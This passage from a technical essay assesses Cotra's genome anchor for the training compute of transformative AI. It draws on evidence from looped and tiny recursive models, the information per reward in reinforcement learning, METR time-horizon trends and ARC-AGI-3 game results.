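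Developers have mostly moved towards fewer operations per parameter. Gao and colleagues point out that leading models increasingly use mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. Their ordinary model with 30 billion parameters uses only 3 billion for each token, so it performs about 0.2 FLOP per parameter per token, a tenth of the usual rate.

We would expect this from Cotra's argument, but commercial language models are a biased test of it. Customers value factual knowledge, and storing it takes parameters. Zhu and colleagues found that networks stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops, although looped networks were much better at combining the facts they had stored. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) similarly found that looped models did almost as well on simple reasoning tasks as equally deep models with several times as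 many parameters, but memorised less than ordinary models that used the same computation.

Marchenko and colleagues saw the same pattern after training looped and ordinary models on identical data. With three loops, their model with 1.4 billion parameters used about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 3.9 billion. It nearly matched the larger model on school mathematics problems, with 81.6% against 82.8%, but scored only 58.9% against 67.9% on a test of common sense. The larger model also took less computation to train, because the looped one used four loops in training.

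A genome-sized learner would learn its facts afresh in each run, so language models' limited need for extra loops is only weak evidence against it. But a looped model has little room to store what it learns in a run, because repeating a layer doesn't add connections that experience can change. Repetition does enlarge the model's temporary record of the text, since standard implementations keep a separate set of entries for each loop (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). A design that unfolds into a larger network could use all the new connections for learning.

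### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

Compact networks have a clearer advantage when training data are scarce. In *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with about 7 million parameters, learned to solve hard Sudokus and mazes, as well as puzzles from ARC. In each ARC puzzle, the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, must work out the unstated rule that relates the grids in each pair, and applies it to a new grid.

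The network keeps a draft answer and working notes. In each cycle, it revises the notes six times and then the answer once. It runs this cycle three times and repeats the whole procedure up to 16 times, so the same small network is used up to 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 times on one puzzle.

With two attempts per puzzle, it solved 44.6% of the first ARC set and 7.8% of the harder second set. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and 4.9%, but a system built on xAI's Grok-4 reached 79.6% and 29.4%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the work won first place among the papers in the 2025 contest. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes a simplified successor that raised the scores to 50.0% and 8.3%.

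Adding parameters to the original model by giving it four layers instead of two, with about the same computation, lowered its accuracy on Sudoku from 87.4% to 79.5%. A network with 27 million parameters that answered in a single pass solved none of the Sudokus. The training set contained only 1,000 distinct Sudokus, plus shuffled copies, and Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit, learning the training examples too closely to handle new ones. When data were scarce but computation was not, using a few parameters many times worked better than using more parameters fewer times, which is the best evidence so far for the intuition behind the first reading.

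The ratio of computation to parameters is also very high. A 30-by-30 grid has 900 cells, and the network applies its parameters to every cell each time it runs:

2 × 336 × 900 = 6e5 FLOP per parameter per puzzle

If a person needs a minute for such a puzzle, this is about 1e4 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. On ARC, the model also solves 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and gives the most common answer. That raises the figure to 1e7, almost exactly what the genome anchor requires.

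Most of this computation adds little accuracy. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public version of the model and found that it solved 29.25% of the first set without voting and 40% with it. Voting takes a thousand times as much computation and added fewer than 11 points. With voting, accuracy was 38.25% after the first recursion step, and the remaining steps added about two points. Another factor of 900 comes from applying the same parameters to every cell, which is normal in networks that process images. Cotra left such networks out of her ordinary range because she thought them less representative of a transformative model.

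The count of 7 million parameters also omits a large table. On ARC, every altered version of every puzzle has its own identifier of 512 trained numbers. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 versions of each, the table has about 490 million numbers. Counting the table lowers the ratio by a factor of about 70.

When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced these identifiers with a blank or random one, the model's accuracy fell to zero. They suggest that the model uses each identifier to look up a stored procedure for that puzzle. A person can work out the rule of a new puzzle from its examples, but this model would first need more training to create an identifier for it. The model is therefore a poor example of the quick learning that the genome anchor's model would have to do.

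### Can gradients search such a space?

Cotra's third objection is that there was very little evidence that gradient descent could find a transformative setting of the 7.5e8 numbers, even if researchers found a mapping from those numbers to brain-sized learners and one such setting existed. The path to it might be more winding than in ordinary networks, training might have to continue until it had almost stopped making progress, or gradients might be unusable. The amount of data needed would then probably grow faster with the number of parameters than it does in today's networks.

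A compact design may be hard to train. Each parameter acts millions of times and each result feeds into later ones, so a tiny change to a parameter can have a huge or erratic effect by the end. Calculating an exact gradient also requires storing or recomputing every intermediate step. Jolicoeur-Martineau ran out of memory when she doubled the number of times the notes were revised in each cycle. Even in the standard version, she calculated gradients through only seven consecutive uses of the network at a time, out of 336. A less demanding approximation that covered only the last two uses cut accuracy on Sudoku from 87.4% to 56.5%. In language models, Schwethelm and colleagues found that calculating gradients for only the last few loops lowered φ from 0.46 to 0.38, so each loop became less useful.

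Looped training is also often unstable. Zhu and colleagues began with eight loops but reduced the number to four because of sudden jumps in the loss. In some runs by Marchenko and colleagues, the part of the model that controls when to stop looping learned to stop after the first loop, and this was not visible in the loss. When Glass and colleagues retrained the Tiny Recursive Model on Sudoku, its accuracy on new puzzles peaked at 88.3% and then fell to 77.3% by the end of training, although its accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising.

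Fairly simple changes have fixed many of these problems. Marchenko and colleagues increased the learning rate gradually at the start and penalised the model more strongly for favouring one stopping point, and a later run stayed stable for 1.48 trillion tokens. Glass and colleagues made some parts of the network's memory change more slowly than others, and read its answer only from the slow parts. This version peaked at 92.1% and finished at 91.2%. With no slow parts, it solved 99% of the training puzzles but only 55% of new ones.

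So far, gradient descent has successfully trained networks that reuse parameters when researchers have designed the network carefully. But they have tested it with between two and a few hundred repetitions, while the genome anchor's model would use each parameter millions of times per subjective second for years.

If the search were fairly inefficient and training needed a hundred times as much data as Cotra assumed, the estimate would rise from 3e33 to 3e35 FLOP, which is still about 300 times less than the long-horizon network's 1e38.

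### High reuse and general ability

The table compares the models by how intensively they use their parameters. It assumes 3.5 tokens or passes per subjective second for language models and generated networks, and one minute per ARC puzzle. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn kept improving on reasoning tests until it used as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters.

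| Model | Parameters | FLOP per parameter per subjective second | Further increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, a tenth active | 3e10 | 0.7 | 19 million times |
| Ordinary language model | any number | 7 | 1.9 million times |
| Ouro, four loops | 1.4e9 or 2.6e9 | 28 | 480,000 times |
| Huginn, at the computation of a 50-billion model | 3.5e9 | 100 | 130,000 times |
| Generated network, 1,000 weights per parameter | varies | 7,000 | 1,900 times |
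| Tiny Recursive Model, one version of the puzzle | 7e6 | 1e4 | 1,300 times |
| The same with 1,000 votes | 7e6 | 1e7 | 1.3 times |
| The same with votes, counting identifiers | 5e8 | 1.4e5 | about 90 times |
| Genome anchor | 7.5e8 | 1.3e7 | none |

The models with broad abilities are near the top of the table. Ouro can answer science questions, write code and solve math problems, but it uses its parameters only four times as intensively as an ordinary language model. The Tiny Recursive Model gets much closer to the required ratio, but each trained copy handles only one kind of puzzle. The variant that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes, even when trained on them. The model also performs only about 7e13 FLOP per subjective second, even with 1,000 votes, which is less than a hundredth of the brain-level computation that the genome anchor assumes.

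Cotra allowed two to five years for finding such a design, and none had been published when that period ended in 2025. This counts against the first reading, but not decisively, because she assumed a serious effort to build a transformative model, and no one is known to have made such an effort with a compact design. Better evidence would be networks generated from a fixed number of parameters that learned new tasks better as the mapping unfolded them to larger sizes, since the genome anchor requires a compact description to do this. Shuvaev and colleagues observed improved adaptation, which is a small step toward such evidence.

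## Second reading: a limit on how much must be learned from slow feedback

On the second reading of the genome anchor, the transformative model is an ordinary large network, not a compact design that someone has to invent. The size of the genome only helps to estimate how many of the model's data points have to be years long. Cotra found this more plausible than the first reading, but remained somewhat sceptical because models had a poor record at learning new video games. Later work on language models provides good evidence that a network that has already learned a lot can learn from far fewer rewards than it has parameters, but there is much less evidence that the genome gives the right number.

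In evolution, feedback on whether a genetic change helped came roughly once a generation, and the resulting human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. Adults know far more than that, but they learned it during their lives, often from feedback that came within seconds. The argument is that if only a small core of abilities, such as learning efficiently, requires feedback over years, developers could teach a network everything else with short data points that take little computation.

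The long-horizon neural network anchor instead assumes that each of the network's 3e14 parameters increases the amount of slow feedback needed. On the second reading, that amount depends on how much must be learned from slow feedback, so a larger network does not need more.

### Three views of how fast and slow feedback combine

Cotra had heard three views on this, and thought people's intuitions about them explained much of their disagreement over when transformative AI would arrive.

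- Short horizons dominate. Predicting the next word gives feedback at every step, and the concepts a model forms this way carry over to other skills with little further training.
- Long horizons dominate. A sizeable share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, has to concern slow skills, above all learning new things over months or years. If 1% of the data points last five and a half years, the average horizon is at least 20 days.
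- The need for data decays exponentially. Each timescale needs only a fixed fraction of the data that the next shorter one needs, because skills partly carry over from short tasks to long ones.

She was at first most sympathetic to the view that long horizons dominate, but ended up very uncertain. There are reasons to expect at least some carry-over from short horizons to long ones. A large model trained on arithmetic with longer and longer numbers would probably learn the rules, and could then handle numbers longer than any in its training. People also make plans that extend well beyond one generation, although natural selection gave their ancestors no direct feedback over such periods.

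Cotra describes the second reading as a version of the view that long horizons dominate, in which the genome sets the size of the part learned from slow feedback. This is a good description of how the computation is distributed, but the slow part makes up far less than 1% of the data.

### A worked example

Suppose a network with 3e14 parameters needs one short data point per parameter, each lasting 32 subjective seconds, the middle of Cotra's short range:

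1e16 × 32 × 3e14 = 9.6e31 FLOP

It also needs one long data point of about five and a half years for every byte of the genome, which adds the 1.3e33 FLOP calculated earlier. The total is 1.4e33 FLOP, about half the genome anchor's stated median and 70,000 times less than the long-horizon network's 1e38. Only 2.5 data points per million are long, but they account for 93% of the computation. The average horizon is 32 + 433 = 465 seconds, or just under eight minutes.

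An exponential decay can produce almost the same mixture. In Cotra's case with a share of 80%, where the average horizon is 15 minutes, data points with horizons of 1e8 seconds or more make up 0.2^8 of the total, or 2.6 in a million. The close match is a coincidence, but it means someone who expects skills to carry over strongly from short tasks to long ones could reach much the same estimate without considering the genome.

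On this reading, the estimate can't fall below about 1e32 FLOP, because the network needs that much training on short data points even if it has almost nothing to learn from slow feedback. On the first reading, a smaller genome would keep lowering the estimate. The short and long data points take equal amounts of computation when there are about 55 million long ones. The minimum is uncertain, since it would be 3e30 FLOP with short horizons of one second and 3e33 FLOP with horizons of 1,000 seconds.

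### What one life can teach a genome

The example uses one long data point per byte. The choice of a byte has no biological basis, so it helps to ask how much information natural selection can gain from one life.

Kimura put the limit at one bit per generation. At that rate, the hundreds of millions of generations that Cotra thinks shaped animals' ability to learn could have added between 10 and 100 megabytes, a range that includes the 83 megabytes of conserved DNA. In 1995 the physicist Robert Worden argued that the limit holds with or without sexual reproduction. David MacKay disagreed, because sex combines useful mutations from different parents. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), a sexual species can gain information in proportion to the square root of the number of genetic positions involved, when only animals above some cutoff breed.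 With a million positions, that would be on the order of a thousand bits per generation. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), Worden replied that MacKay's model, in which the effects of genes on fitness simply add up, was too unrealistic to apply to any living species.

A more general result comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection makes the outcome of evolution differ from what chance alone would produce, and prove this limit:

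bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is the number of parents that selection acts on for each offspring, one or two. C measures how unequally individuals reproduce. With N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. A million generations could then add 6e8 bits, a tenth of what the genome can hold. Hledík and colleagues think the genome is unlikely to have gained this much, because strong selection adds fewer bits for the same inequality and changing conditions can undo earlier gains.

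The dispute over sex matters less for the genome anchor than it seems, because a long data point is one life, not one generation. Dividing the limit by N gives k × C bits per life, or 0.06 in the example. C would be one if half the population reproduced equally and the other half not at all. Stronger selection raises C, but most of the extra effect is wasted. On this evidence, one life supplies at most about one bit, and probably much less.

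That suggests Cotra's count is at least eight times too low, since a byte is eight bits. But her count also covers the whole genome, and selection maintains only about a tenth of it. These two errors almost cancel. The 332 million conserved bases hold at most 6.6e8 bits, so one life per bit comes to at most 6.6e8 lives, compared with her 7.5e8.

The amount of conserved DNA is only a rough guide to how much information a genome holds. Hledík and colleagues point out that DNA with no detectable selection may still hold a lot of information in total. In one of their simulations, selection stored only 0.09 bits at each of 1,000 positions, for a total of 88 bits.

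Some of the genome's information also did not come from feedback over years. Basic cell machinery evolved in ancestors whose generations lasted days or less, so the part learned from slow feedback should be smaller than the whole genome. This fits the second reading, which treats the genome as an upper limit.

The harder problem is that the amount learned does not determine how many lives it takes to learn it. By the earlier estimate of 2e31 nematode lives, evolution took more than 1e21 lives for each bit the genome can hold, far from the theoretical limit of one bit per life. Training would have to come far closer to that limit.

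### What one reward can teach a network

Language models are now trained with a small-scale version of this mixture. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning often gives a single reward at the end of a long attempt, such as when the answer is correct or the code passes its tests.

Toby Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimated that a model can gain about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, but less than one bit per 10,000 tokens in the reinforcement learning behind early reasoning models. For agents working on tasks that take people an hour or two, the figure is probably less than one bit per million tokens. These are upper limits on what a model could learn. A bit from reinforcement learning may also be more valuable, because it nearly always matters whether an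 attempt succeeded, while pretraining text includes unimportant details such as the wording of casual internet comments.

A reward that only marks success or failure carries at most one bit of information on average. It reaches that maximum when the model succeeds half the time, because the result is then hardest to predict. At a success rate of 1%, the reward carries about 0.08 bits, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing from it. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast calculates bits per FLOP as samples per FLOP times bits per sample, both of which are lower for long, hard tasks.

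Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains why policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, can learn only about a bit from the reward for each attempt. These methods make whatever the model did in a better-than-average attempt more likely. The reward enters the calculation only as one number, so the limit holds regardless of the model's size or the length of the attempt.

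A model could learn more if developers gave credit for partial success or trained it to predict what it observes as it acts. An agent that lived for five years in a simulated world could learn a great deal from its observations before it received any final reward. The limit of one bit therefore applies only to what the agent has to learn from the outcome. This favours the second reading, on which most learning within a long life comes from fast feedback.

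### Few parameters, but many episodes

Thinking Machines tested whether learning from rewards requires changing all of a network's parameters. They compared ordinary training, which changes every parameter, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small adapter. On mathematics problems, training the smallest adapters worked as well as ordinary training. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest adapter had only 3 million. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits, so even the smallest adapter had more than enough capacity.

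In a larger comparison, adapters of every size also learned at almost the same rate per episode as the full network. This supports one half of the second reading. In Cotra's formula, the data needed grows as a power of the number of parameters being trained, but here training over a thousand times as many parameters did not require more episodes. After pretraining, the number of rewards needed seems to depend on the task.

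The same result weakens the other half of this reading, because the smallest adapters did not need fewer episodes either. Knowing that a skill fits in a small number of parameters is therefore not enough to estimate how many rewards it takes to learn.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with an even more extreme experiment, which trained only a few numbers that set the strength of fixed random changes throughout a network. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised a model with about 7.6 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. With 120 it reached 95%. Training on worked answers instead gave 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that a reward singles out what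 matters, while a model trained on worked answers also has to absorb their irrelevant details.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. Another table by Morris and colleagues, which takes its baselines from a different study, gives the same untrained model 88.2% on these problems, which would leave a gain of only three or four points. Harder tests give a better measure. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 55.2% with all of them trained, so 13 were enough for about two-thirds of the gain. For a related model specialised in mathematics, training 196 parameters achieved less than a third of the gain from training all of them.

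It is also unclear how much the model learned, since it may already have been able to do the mathematics and only needed to write longer answers. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, possibly because their pretraining data included similar problems. The experiments, all in mathematics, show that a reward can bring out an ability with a tiny change to the model, which is much easier than using rewards to build the ability to learn.

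The training took three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, or 90,000 episodes. Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, so the run used about 430 episodes for every bit it could store. Some of those episodes were probably unnecessary, but the ratio shows how much a count based on stored information can underestimate the episodes needed. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) report that the result of reinforcement learning can fit in a few kilobytes, but that training directly with so few parameters often works poorly because rewards are sparse. They instead train a larger version first and then train a small one to copy it.

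The table shows the total computation in the worked example for different numbers of long data points. Each total includes the 9.6e31 FLOP of short training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million episodes, according to Thinking Machines.

| Long data points | Number | Total FLOP | Share of computation spent on long data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as R1-Zero's episodes | 5.3e6 | 1.1e32 | 9% |
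| One per bit of a tenth of the conserved DNA | 6.6e7 | 2.1e32 | 54% |
| One per bit of conserved DNA | 6.6e8 | 1.2e33 | 92% |
| One per byte of the genome | 7.5e8 | 1.4e33 | 93% |
| One per bit of the genome | 6e9 | 1.0e34 | 99% |
| One per 0.06 bits of conserved DNA | 1.1e10 | 1.9e34 | over 99% |
| 430 per bit of conserved DNA | 2.9e11 | 5e35 | over 99% |

Even the last row is 200 times below the long-horizon network's 1e38, but the rows differ by a factor of almost 5,000, so the case for a large reduction is much stronger than the case for any particular number. If the core is as small as a tenth of the conserved DNA, slow feedback no longer accounts for most of the computation.

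R1-Zero can also be roughly compared with Cotra's assumption of about one data point per parameter. Its base model has 671 billion parameters, so it learned from one episode for every 130,000 parameters. The worked example has one long data point for every 400,000 parameters. The two ratios are fairly close, which is consistent with this reading but does not confirm it, because R1-Zero learned to solve problems with checkable answers and each episode lasted a few subjective hours at most.

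### Where the computation goes

The balance of training has moved quickly towards slow feedback. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes used 12,000 tokens, the figure Ord cites for a hard mathematics problem, they used about 64 billion tokens in total. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion, so reinforcement learning accounted for well under 1% of the training tokens in early 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used one base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months improved its models only through further training, mainly by using more computation for reinforcement learning.

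By 2026 some developers were using more computation for this stage than for pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a coding model that had 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, and whose post-training took more computation than pretraining its base model. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a company graphic in which Cursor's own further training makes up about 85% of the total computation for that later version.

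A share of 85% is close to the 93% in the worked example, but this is weak evidence. Cursor's further training may include more text prediction as well as reinforcement learning, as it did for Composer 2. A company also chooses how much further training to do based on what improves its product, and these models are specialised in coding. The share would be stronger evidence if developers had found that general abilities stopped improving without this training, and if the training episodes lasted months instead of hours.

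Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor also found that better text prediction before reinforcement learning led to better performance after it. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of what full training achieved. Both results support the idea that a network that has learned more from fast feedback has less left to learn from rewards. They don't show how much is left to learn when the rewards take years to arrive.

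Ord suspects that this stage teaches narrow skills in depth, while the breadth of language models comes from pretraining. If he is right, a slow core made up of general learning ability would be especially hard to teach with rewards and would require well over one long data point per bit.

### Long tasks and long training episodes

If short training carries over to long tasks, models should be able to complete tasks much longer than their training episodes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures software tasks by how long they take a person. It calls the task length at which a model succeeds half the time the model's time horizon. This differs from Cotra's effective horizon, which concerns feedback during training.

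The length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has grown fast. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In November 2026, METR reported continued rapid improvement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles every 3.6 months.

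The exact lengths are uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower the lengths by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

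The time a person needs for these tasks is a poor measure of how long a model's attempt lasts. Comparing that time with R1's training episodes, which ran up to 32,000 tokens, or about three subjective hours, therefore doesn't show that models now work far beyond the lengths they trained on. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take people an hour and a half. A person would need three or four days to read that much text, so the attempt lasts about 50 times as long as the person's work. If the same ratio held for GPT-6 Astra, its attempt at a week-long task would last nearly three subjective months.

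Leading developers rarely publish the length of their training episodes. The growth in task length is strong evidence that skills learned from short feedback carry over to long work if episodes are still only hours long, but little evidence if developers have lengthened them in step with the tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses Ord's related argument that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but warns that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

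METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It adds that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A core of abilities that models can learn only from slow feedback would produce this pattern, but so would a lack of clear standards for judging success. Testing models on tasks whose results are clear but take months to arrive would help to distinguish the two explanations.

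## The evidence from learning new games

Cotra's main empirical argument counts against both readings of the genome anchor. If a genome's worth of slow feedback can produce a good learner, then a simpler learner, with a smaller brain and a much shorter life, should have been affordable to train in 2020. Her test case was a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. Nobody had such a model, although the genome anchor implies that it would have cost a few million dollars to train.

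### The argument and its two prices

The argument has five premises:

- People need a few hours to learn to play a new video game well, so a data point can be one subjective hour long.
- The model has to be larger than a bee's brain but can be smaller than a mouse's. Cotra assumed 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, a tenth of her estimate for a mouse, and 3e9 parameters for an ordinary network of that speed.
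- A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, so the genome anchor gives 7.5e8 parameters for a mouse too.
- Training needs about one data point per parameter.
- Researchers had made serious attempts, and would have succeeded if the task were this cheap.

On the first reading, the training run takes:

1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8 = 2.7e23 FLOP

At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that costs $2.7 million. Cotra gives $2.25 million, which would be right if each data point were 3,000 seconds long. On the second reading, the ordinary network would also need one short data point for each of its 3e9 parameters, but at 32 seconds each, these add only 4% to the cost.

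If every parameter of the ordinary network increases the number of hour-long data points needed, the training run takes about 2.3e25 FLOP, or $230 million, which she rounded to $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a skill with little commercial value. At the lower price, cost could not explain why no such model existed, so she called its absence "substantial evidence against this hypothesis". GPT-3 could already pick up some tasks from a few examples, but she did not count these because a person would need less than a minute for them and would learn nothing new.

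The two estimates are closer than they appear, because Cotra used a different data rule for each. She applied her general rule, with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, to the ordinary network, but assumed one data point per parameter for the genome-sized network. The table compares them under the same rule.

| Data rule | Ordinary network | Genome anchor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra calculated them | $230 million | $2.7 million | 87 |
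| K = 1,700 for both | $230 million | $77 million | 3 |
| K = 100 for both | $14 million | $4.5 million | 3 |
| One data point per parameter for both | $11 million | $2.7 million | 4 |

The ratio is small because an ordinary network of this size has only four times as many parameters as the genome has bytes. A network as large as a human brain would have 400,000 times as many, so a mouse-sized test does little to distinguish the genome anchor from the long-horizon network. If $77 million is the right price, the lack of a model is no harder to explain than it was at $230 million. If $2.7 million is right, the ordinary network would have cost only $11 million, and its absence is almost as strong a reason to doubt the rival hypothesis.

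### Would anyone have built it by 2020?

The absence of a model is strong evidence against the genome anchor only if somebody would probably have built one had the anchor been right. Suppose the chance of somebody building one was 90% if the anchor was right and negligible if it was wrong. Finding no model then divides the odds on the genome anchor by ten. If the first chance was 50% instead, the odds halve, and if it was 10%, they fall by only a tenth.

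A figure near 90% is hard to defend. A run of 2.7e23 FLOP would have been nearly three times as large as AlphaStar's training run, the largest of 2019. Cotra referred to "various attempts" at meta-learning without saying how much computation they used, and one would expect small attempts to fail. She had also said that the skill was not worth much.

The choice of a mouse is doubtful too. *Adaptive Intelligence*, a 2024 review, uses mice exploring a maze as an example of rapid learning in animals, but navigating a maze is much simpler than working out the rules of a game. Cotra acknowledged that the behaviours she had seen mice learn were simpler than video games and took less time. She argued that evolution selected mice for survival, so a model of the same size trained only to learn should do much better. That may be true, but no animal the size of a mouse learns games at human speed, and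 the cost of training is proportional to the FLOP per second the model uses. If the model had to match a human brain, at 1e15 FLOP per second, the run would cost $27 billion.

The hour-long horizon also differs from the genome anchor's, which is the length of a generation, or about ten weeks for a mouse. With data points of that length, the price rises from $2.7 million to $4.5 billion.

People also bring years of experience to a new game. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes this point about driving, which teenagers learn in about 30 hours, but only after nearly two decades of other learning. On the first reading, a genome-sized model would have to learn the game in an hour using only what its 7.5e8 parameters encoded at the start, which is harder than what people do. The second reading avoids this problem because its network has already learned a lot from fast feedback.

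### The need for many different games

Even a well-funded attempt could have failed because there were too few different games to train on. One hour-long data point for each of 7.5e8 parameters comes to about 86,000 years of play. AlphaStar played for 400,000 subjective years, so that much play was feasible, but it played only StarCraft. A model trained on the same few games can do well by memorising them, without becoming good at learning new ones.

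DeepMind later ran an experiment close to the one Cotra had in mind. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, a large transformer trained by meta-learning in XLand, a simulated world with more than 1e40 possible tasks. Rewards were sparse, and an automatic curriculum selected the tasks. On tasks it had not seen in training, AdA adapted about as quickly as trained human players.

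The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger versions of AdA did better only when the pool of tasks was large enough, and otherwise overfitted. The genome anchor's formula counts the computation for each episode, but has no term for the work of supplying enough varied tasks.

AdA is the best evidence that an outer loop of this kind can work. It weakened the factual premise in 2023, although all its test tasks came from the world it had trained in. A stricter test would use games that were not designed for training the model.

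### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC contests, released such a test in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 turn-based games, 110 of them private, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player uses a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, and the later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. People can finish a game within about 20 minutes. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

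The score measures how much experience a player needs. For each level, it is the number of actions a good but not exceptional human player took, divided by the number the model took, squared. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human gets 1% for that level, so trying moves at random earns almost nothing. In the summer of 2025, the winner of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* had scored 12.58% on three private games, largely by brute-force search. That method did badly once efficiency counted.

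At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Six years after Cotra wrote, her premise still looked sound, and the cost of training no longer explained it, because GPT-4's training had used about 2.1e25 FLOP, almost exactly her estimate for an ordinary network that learns new games.

The position changed within six months. The table gives scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, alongside scores for the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

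| Model | Month in 2026 | Static puzzles | New games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup with an adapter for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

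The difference is mainly in memory. As ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. The standard setup is better for comparing developers, but the adapted one is fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember their reasoning between moves.

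With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Cotra had asked for a model that could learn a complex new skill in several subjective minutes, and GPT-6 Astra can do this. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The games also last minutes, whereas the genome anchor's model has to learn over years.

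Developers may have trained on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour code for the earlier puzzles without being given it, which suggests that it had seen many of them. The private games deliberately differ from the public ones, so memorising the 25 public games would not be enough, but a developer could still generate thousands of new games for practice. That would make the scores weaker evidence of general ability, but it would also closely resemble the outer loop that Cotra described.

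### How large the successful models are

Leading developers rarely disclose the size of their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is the usual way to build a large language model rather than a search for a compact learner.

A run's price gives a rough estimate of its computation. GPT-6 Astra's run, which scored 99.9%, cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $340 a game. At Cotra's price for computation, $340 would buy 3.4e19 FLOP. Her mouse-sized model would use 3.6e14 FLOP in an hour of play, about 95,000 times less, and a human brain performs roughly 1e18 in 20 minutes. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because OpenAI's prices include its profit and hardware has become cheaper since 2020. Even so, the first models to learn these games at human speed used computation on the scale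 of a human brain or above, far more than the mouse-sized model would.

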